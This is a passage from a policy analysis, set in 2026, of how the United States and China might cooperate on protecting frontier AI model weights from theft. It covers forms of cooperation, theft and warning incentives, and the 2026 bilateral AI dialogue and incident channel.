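A Chinese developer that publishes a model within months needs only ordinary computer security, which it can buy at home. Beijing has more reason to want help protecting flagships such as Qwen4-Max, anything DeepSeek withholds under its new policy, and models that officials refuse to license for export. It would probably worry most about American intelligence agencies stealing those models, and Washington has no reason to help prevent that. The two governments' interests overlap mainly in preventing theft by criminals and other states.

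Chinese officials would also distrust security products designed in America. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States monitor them. In June a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw one of its models from the public, and MacCarthy compares the withdrawal to a kill switch. A Chinese company would have even more to fear from an American device that held its weights, since a hidden fault could expose them or make them unusable. Pakistani officials had the same worry about American locks on their nuclear weapons.

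A published design avoids much of this problem. Chinese engineers can inspect it, change it and build it with their own chips, as Huawei's researchers have already done with one form of confidential computing. Beijing might still object to a standard from a group of US allies. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to CCTV News (央视新闻).

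Beijing also has to consider what it would lose if American companies' models became harder to steal. There is no public evidence that China has stolen the weights of a leading US model, but a capable intelligence service would value the chance to do so. If such a service had a 5% chance each year of stealing a model worth 60 units to China, that chance would be worth 3 units a year, and China would lose 1.5 units a year under an agreement that halved it. Replacing the loss of 1 in the table with 1.5 would reduce China's benefit from cooperating while withholding its best models from 2.88 to 2.38.

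If the chance of theft were 20%, however, China would lose 6 from halving it, turning its benefit into a loss of about 2.1. A government whose spies were doing well would therefore have a reason to refuse, even if it had many secrets of its own. This matters little for a discussion of public standards, which would hardly change American defences, but more for an agreement that committed both countries to stronger security. Even then, US developers have their own reasons to improve security, so Beijing would lose only the chances to steal that the agreement ended earlier than developers would have.

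### Five forms of cooperation

The possible forms of cooperation differ greatly in what they would reveal.

| Form | What each side reveals | Possible benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national standards | Published rules | Better basic protection in both countries | Neither knows whether the other's companies comply |
| Mutual pledges to reach a security level | A target and a date | A minimum for dangerous secret models | Hard to check |
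| Notice of stolen weights | That a model exists and that its protection failed | Time for others to prepare | The other government may be the thief |
| Joint research on verification | Methods and their limits | A way to check pledges | Takes years, and a partner could plant a flaw |
| Exchange of defensive detail | Configurations and known weaknesses | The largest improvement in defence | Also the most useful to a thief |

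Parallel standards require the least trust. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, uses "parallel" for talks in which each country shares what it has learned and then acts for its own reasons. For weight security, each government could write its own requirements for companies that hold dangerous models, and the two could compare published drafts. China could then rely on Chinese equipment, and neither country's plans would depend on the other keeping a promise. But each would still have to guess whether the other's companies followed the rules.

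A mutual pledge would go further by setting a minimum security level, which could be defined using RAND's scale. Both governments might accept SL3, which is aimed at criminals and insiders, more easily than SL4, because each could still spy on the other. By one estimate, the leading US developers were already near SL3, so they would have to change little. Chinese developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate their level.

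The pledge could be limited to models that a developer had withheld as too dangerous to publish, so that China could continue its open releases without breaking it. Each government could audit its own companies and report whether they had reached the agreed level, but the other would have to trust the report or ask to see much more. A false report could be worse than no pledge if it led the other side to expect protection that didn't exist.

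Warning another country about stolen weights reveals less than explaining how the thief got in. A Chinese official could tell Washington that someone had stolen a model unusually good at attacking hospital software, and American hospitals could start looking for flaws it could exploit. The warning would still reveal that the model existed, which might be a secret. It might also come late, since companies can be slow to notice what an intruder has reached, as Fireworks AI was.

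The victim's government may also suspect the government it would be warning. Suppose a warning is worth 3 units to the victim's country if criminals took the weights, but costs it 6 if the other government did, because the thief then learns that investigators have found the theft. If q is the chance that the other government was responsible, the warning is worth sending when

3(1 − q) > 6q

or when q is below one third. China would be an obvious suspect in the theft of a leading US model, so Washington might well stay silent. The United States has less reason to steal a Chinese model that is weaker than its own, although its spies might want to find out what the model can do. China may therefore find it easier to warn Washington than Washington would find it to warn China. Either government could wait until it had ruled the other out, but defenders would lose some of the time that the warning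 was meant to give them.

Joint research on verification could eventually make a pledge easier to check, for instance by improving remote attestation, a way to prove what software a chip is running. US export controls would make it hard to test a method in China on the most advanced American chips, so each country might have to test on its own hardware using a common specification. This research would not help with models that Chinese developers withhold in the next few months.

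Exchanging details of their defenses would improve security the most, but the United States has more reason to refuse this than any other form of cooperation. The two governments could cooperate in more limited ways. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that both countries test AI used in military decisions before deploying it, and notes that they could do this without sharing weights, source code or classified data.

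### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026, but the two governments formalised it only in September. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the dialogue now existed. Bessent also said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published the next day, described the two teams as already holding talks on the subject.

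Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match on the main points, which are a dialogue about risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept to "AI".

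Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency, also referred to the "next round", which suggests that officials counted their September discussions as the first. However, when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

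Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November Bessent had said that either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Theft of a dangerous model would fit Bessent's description, but officials have not said whether they would treat it as an incident.

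In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next discussions to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

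The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent reported the next day that Xi and Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks include the phrase "minimum guardrails", so it is weak evidence of a further commitment.

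The promised November round may not have taken place as a separate meeting. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, and by 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a session of specialists. They may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the round, or officials may have met unannounced. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention the theft of weights. Officials could have raised it privately, but the public aims of the talks had moved away from weight theft since May, when Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

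### Proposals for the talks and the sceptics' replies

MacCarthy and Schonander, whose Brookings proposal appeared in July, want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts in government, with no bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities and reduces the risks. Their list of subjects includes ways to "harden attack surfaces", or leave an intruder fewer ways in, so the exchange could cover public standards for protecting weights. They would exclude export controls, restrictions on open models and access to US models from the discussion.

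One proposed model is the 2024 statement by Presidents Xi and Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country thought the policy was sensible for its own reasons, so the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. The two governments could make a similar statement about guarding dangerous model weights, because neither wants criminals to have them.

McGuire thinks the United States should seek agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development, and should accept modest limits on its own. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments agree on red lines for several dangers, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas go beyond what the next phase of talks can achieve, and would consider red lines only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

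The most valuable red line would be a promise by each government not to steal the other's weights, but secret theft is very hard to detect or prove. The two countries tried a similar promise in 2015, when Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. US officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Both governments would give up less by promising to act against criminals who steal weights, since neither would have to stop its own spying.

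Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. It notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to Anthropic's. If American and Chinese tests identify the same models as dangerous, the governments will more easily agree on which secret models need strong protection.

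Other proposals focus on regular contact. In their 2026 article *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argue for routine contact before an emergency. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that US-China talks can last if they are regular, cover a narrow subject and are useful to both sides.

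Sceptics can point to the history of emergency lines between the US and China. War on the Rocks contrasts the US-Soviet hotline, which Washington and Moscow used dozens of times, with the presidential phone link that American and Chinese officials announced in April 1998. US calls went unanswered after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001.

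Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds that China left a later military line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. A call on that line requires 48 hours' notice, and nobody on it has the expertise to judge an AI incident. Logogram still recommends a channel, with specialists and faster procedures. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recounts that China also suspended several regular military and law enforcement dialogues after Pelosi's visit.

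This history is more discouraging for some AI incidents than for others. If an American model attacked a Chinese network, Chinese officials might be too angry or suspicious to answer, as they were after the bombing. If a criminal group stole a dangerous model from an American company, American officials would be calling to warn of a threat to China as well, so Beijing would have a clear reason to answer. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a related point to Lim and Kok, that the channel requires the two sides to recognise shared weaknesses but not trust each other's strategic aims. Agreed contacts and categories of incident would help officials establish the facts early.

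Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, tells Lim and Kok that the governments could easily set up a channel, but he doubts that they will use it effectively or that it will reduce competition. Lim and Kok also note that the plan has no role for private companies. This is a serious gap for stolen weights, because the developer will usually be the first to discover the theft. A company may want to finish its investigation before telling anyone, or may fear how customers and investors will react. The two governments can warn each other in time only if their developers are willing, or legally required, to report thefts quickly.
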